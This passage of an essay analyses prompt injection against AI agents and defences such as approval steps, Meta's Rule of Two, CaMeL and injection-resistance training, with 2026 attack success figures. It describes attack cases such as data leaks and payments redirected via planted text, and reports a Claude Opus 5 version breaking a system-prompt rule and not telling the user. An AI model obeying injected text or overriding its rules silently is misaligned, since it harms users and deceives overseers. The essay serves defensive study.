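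The researchers overlapped much more than their subjects did. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both *Hidden Voice Commands* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote all three of the multi-author safety reports, and Dario Amodei, who had joined Karnofsky and Tallinn's call in 2011, co-wrote two of them. The acknowledgements in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thank Karnofsky, Ian Goodfellow, who later co-wrote the paper on reprogramming, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who later helped trace prompt injection to role confusion. By 2016, at least, the two groups can't have been unaware of each other. They had divided their topics by whether anyone intended harm, which made it easy for both to leave out an attack that didn't fit neatly on either side.

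Finally, there were few agents to attack. Phones in 2016 could send a text or open a web page, but spoken payments were still a prediction on a slide. Even in 2023, Greshake and colleagues had to build their own assistant. The shortage of agents is a good explanation for why security researchers, who usually test things that exist, did not demonstrate the hijacking of an agent with a mailbox. It does not explain well why the debaters overlooked the problem, because they wrote at length about machines that nobody had built. Some real examples also existed, since trading programs were already acting without human approval.

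Up to 2019, the debate probably overlooked these warnings mostly because people expected a machine's goal to be separate from its data. By the time GPT-3 made that expectation doubtful, researchers were used to treating hostile inputs and the behavior of agents as separate problems, and few products combined the two. Karnofsky, Tallinn and Yudkowsky had a better excuse than the later writers. When Drexler published in 2019, hidden voice commands had been public knowledge for three years, and a Burger King television advert had already triggered viewers' speakers.

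## Whether limits on what an agent may do prevent hijacking

Karnofsky wanted people to carry out the actions the machine chose, in case its goal was wrong. This separation could also help when the goal is right but a stranger has written part of what the machine reads, because a hijacked machine that cannot act cannot send anyone a price list.

Developers of language-model agents now limit them in four main ways. They can require a person to approve each action, or withhold one of the capabilities a thief would need. They can also keep untrusted text away from the component that plans, or train the model to give such text less authority.

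### Asking a person before each action

With an approval step, the model still writes the tool call, but the software shows it to the user and runs it only if she agrees. If the translation bureau's mail assistant had needed approval to send anything, the owner would have seen a message full of price lists, addressed to an "accountant" she had never heard of, and would probably have stopped it.

But she would have had to read it. Suppose the assistant proposes 60 actions each working day and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, so she spends 20 minutes a day checking. If one action in 5,000 comes from a hijacking, she will approve harmless requests for about four months, on average, before she meets a harmful one, and by then she may not be reading closely. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through such requests create only "the illusion of oversight", and that checking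 every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

Approval also covers only the steps that the software treats as actions. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot leaked confidential text by displaying an answer, a step that no one would have thought needed approval. A person can't veto a false summary if she believes it. And some harmful actions look just like legitimate ones, so to catch a payment to the wrong account, the owner would have to compare the account number with one she already trusts.

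Approval therefore works best for actions that are rare, easy to understand and hard to undo. People pay less attention to each request when they have to approve more of an agent's work.

### Withholding one of three capabilities

An outsider can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads text he wrote, has access to private data, and can send that data out. Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". If an agent lacks any one of the three, the outsider can't use it to steal data, even if it follows all his instructions.

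Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. Property C covers more than the third part of Willison's trifecta, because it includes actions such as deleting files, which send nothing to anyone.

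The owner of the bureau could apply the rule in three ways. If the assistant reads mail only from existing clients, it never sees the stranger's message, but it also misses inquiries from new customers. If it has no access to her other mail, it can't tell her which client to answer first. Her best choice is probably to let it read everything but require her approval for mail to anyone who isn't on an approved list. She then checks a few messages a day instead of 60 actions.

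An agent can also change its properties during a task. Meta suggests that an agent could start by searching the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection when it opens internal files. It would then have no way to send private data out, even if a web page had contained instructions to steal it.

Working out which properties an agent has can be difficult. A designer might have thought Copilot had only A and B, because it could not send email, but the image in its answer gave it C. Memory also complicates the question because Meta's rule applies to a single session, so an agent's notes from earlier sessions would have to count as untrusted input. The Alibaba Cloud case showed that trusted sources do not guarantee protection either.

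An agent could still be hijacked even if the rule were applied perfectly. The rule limits what a hijacked agent can do, but Meta acknowledges that it does not cover false answers or an agent's own mistakes.

The same idea applies to all permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential may let the agent into a system without determining what it may do there. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's new list. Its co-chair Steve Wilson, who works for a security company, recommends read-only tools, access no wider than the user's own, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

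### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent into parts, building on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the steps. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Another model reads the untrusted content, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or a date. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and labels every value with its origin. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against human-written rules.

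Suppose the owner asks which client needs an answer first. The planner might write a program that fetches the messages since Friday, has the reading model extract the sender and deadline from each, sorts them and shows her the list. The stranger's paragraph reaches only the reading model. The plan has no step for sending mail, and his paragraph can't add one. In terms of the earlier formula, the software draws the plan from

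p(plan | s, u)

where s is the system prompt and u the user's request. The retrieved content c, which used to stand beside them, is gone. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such agents, reaches the same result: an injection can add no tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

But an attacker may only need the reading model to return a wrong answer. If the owner asks the agent to pay the week's invoices, the plan will rightly include payments. A line in one invoice could make the reading model return the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's, and the agent would then pay the attacker. CaMeL's labels are meant for this case. They record that the account number came from an invoice, and a rule could allow payments only to accounts on the owner's list of suppliers. Somebody has to write that rule, and every new supplier will need an exception.

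The labels work much like the keys in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy. That solution is hard to apply to an ordinary language model because a tool call doesn't show whose request it carries out. CaMeL avoids this problem by having the planner write the calls before untrusted text can influence them. The Frontier Model Forum describes the resulting protection as deterministic because the interpreter provides it without relying on a model to recognize an attack.

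The design fails on some ordinary tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies one class, in which the untrusted text itself specifies what to do. If the owner says "do what this client asks", the planner can't write the steps without reading the client's email, but reading it would remove the protection. A coding agent that has to follow a README file from outside the company has the same problem.

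For tasks that CaMeL can do, the loss of usefulness seems acceptable. AgentDojo is a public set of simulated everyday tasks, such as handling email, with planted injections. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three lighter defences, which filter the available tools, mark untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after untrusted text. The paper describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest".

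CaMeL can also stop leaks that a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, would allow. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can put confidential data in a plausible email, but CaMeL can block that email because of where its contents came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) credits the design with this advantage, but notes that even its restricted Python makes it hard to prove in advance where information may flow.

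### Training models to rank instructions by source

A ranking such as OpenAI's, which gives tool outputs no authority by default, affects an agent only as far as training has taught the model to follow it. Developers typically plant instructions in practice tasks and reward the model for ignoring them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a common form of the reward as

r = T × (1 − H)

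where T is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if it carries out the planted instruction. An assistant that sends the price lists earns nothing. Neither does one that notices the suspicious paragraph and stops work, because the owner still has no summary of her mail.

This is the least intrusive of the four measures. The owner has nothing to approve, the agent keeps all its tools, and it can still learn to follow a README file that she has vouched for. But models sometimes break even rules from the top of the ranking. Anthropic found that a near-final version of Claude Opus 5 used a command-line program to fetch a web page, although its system prompt forbade this. The model mentioned the rule in its written reasoning, then explained it away and did not tell the user.

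Training a model on more attacks does not always make it harder to hijack. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported running two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks. The most effective attack succeeded on 47.5% of the tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

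The researchers repeated the comparison with another training method and another small model, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Out of 40 tasks, the biggest gap was 19 hijacked against 11, which could be partly due to chance, and the gaps in the other settings were only one or two tasks. Both copies had been trained, so the result does not show that training is worse than no training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected model.

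The proposed explanation is still plausible. An attack tool that finds one successful trick, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, can keep earning its reward by rewording that trick. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore teach a model to resist only a few tricks. He and colleagues built their own tool to reward new tricks instead. Attacking programs that kept rewriting their injections then succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

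Training can also make an agent less useful. Before training, the other small model, Llama-8B, completed 40% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking it. After training, it completed between 15% and 30%, depending on the method and the collection, probably because it had learned to give up whenever a harmless document contained something that sounded like an order. The loss isn't inevitable, since Qwen3-4B went from 62% to 65% after the researchers' improved training.

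### Attack success rates in 2026

The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 gives much more detailed figures for a leading model. (Opus 5.5 is now the company's newest Opus model.) The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models could reason before acting.

| Setting | Attempts | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
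|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

For coding and computer use, the added safeguards were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

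These tests were harder than most real attacks in one respect, because the attacking programs had practised on the test scenarios. The program in the coding test had done so against earlier models. A real attacker usually can't practise on the victim's agent. The tables also leave out how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work.

The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* comes from the zero in the last row, which depends on auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without it. Even Claude Mythos 5, which had followed 29.7% of browser injections on its own, followed none when auto mode was on. The safeguards around the model did more here than the model's training. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence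 level.

Such results can mislead when the attacker is determined. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of a commissioned test of auto mode that recorded no successful attacks in 720 runs. A researcher then succeeded in most of a small number of attempts.

Comparing companies is harder. The security firm Gray Swan worked with British and American government institutes and several developers to build a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two less capable versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic, a competitor of Meta and OpenAI, published these numbers. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public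 services, which may have had some. Companies' own documents don't settle the matter, since VentureBeat's comparison of those current in spring 2026 found a single score on known attacks from OpenAI and no injection test from Google.

The resistance of cheap models matters too, because companies are likely to use them for repetitive work such as sorting mail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in October but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

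Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that prevention is impossible in general but getting much better in specific cases. The figures fit this conclusion, although most come from one company.

### A hundred attempts

The earlier calculation for a message that works one time in fifty applies to lower rates too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

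1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Browser agents were near that 1% rate a year ago. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 18%.

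Real attempts are not independent, however. In the computer-use test, the attacking program made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and Opus 5 obeyed 0.54% of the injections. The formula predicts that the program would succeed in about nine scenarios, but all of its roughly 15 successes were in one scenario.

An older result has the same shape. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independence would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.)

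The formula overestimates the risk in these tests because an average success rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. If one agent in a hundred obeys every stranger and the rest obey none, the average rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen agent still have a 1% chance of success. Repetition can also expose the attacker, since someone may notice a hundred strange messages in a mailbox.

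Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If he can see how the agent responds, he can improve each attempt, and p rises as he goes. If he writes to 10,000 copies of the same agent, an average success rate of 1% would mean an average of 100 hijackings per campaign, but most campaigns might produce none and a few might produce thousands.

### Limits on agents and the demand for autonomy

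There is a strong case that restricting an agent limits the damage a hijacking can do. An assistant that can't send mail to unknown addresses won't send a stranger the price lists, however persuasive his message is. This supports Karnofsky's position, and it holds regardless of how often the latest attacks succeed.

Karnofsky's barrier between choosing and acting comes too late to prevent hijacking, because a stranger's text influences the model while it is still choosing. CaMeL instead puts a barrier between reading and choosing, then lets the agent act. The result is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but for many tasks a stranger has less influence over its actions than over an ordinary chatbot's recommendations.

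Gwern's prediction that people would remove the human from the process also looks right. Heaton reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used auto mode by default since mid-August 2026, which replaces requests for permission with an automatic check. Meta admits that some of the most popular uses of agents, such as background processes, will be hard to fit into its rule, and it is studying whether other AI systems could give the approval.

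This erosion doesn't have to make agents less safe. A tired person who approves everything offers almost no protection, and an automatic check is at least as thorough on the sixtieth request as on the first. But the check is another model or classifier, which an attacker may be able to fool. Withholding a permission avoids that risk, because the agent can't take the action even if it is hijacked.

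The pressure Gwern described applies mostly to restrictions that take up people's time, and some restrictions may become less of a burden. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects CaMeL to reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code. The owner of the bureau would probably accept a rule against paying unknown accounts, since it would interrupt her only when she takes on a new supplier. She would have less patience with an assistant that can't do what a client's email asks until she retypes the request herself.
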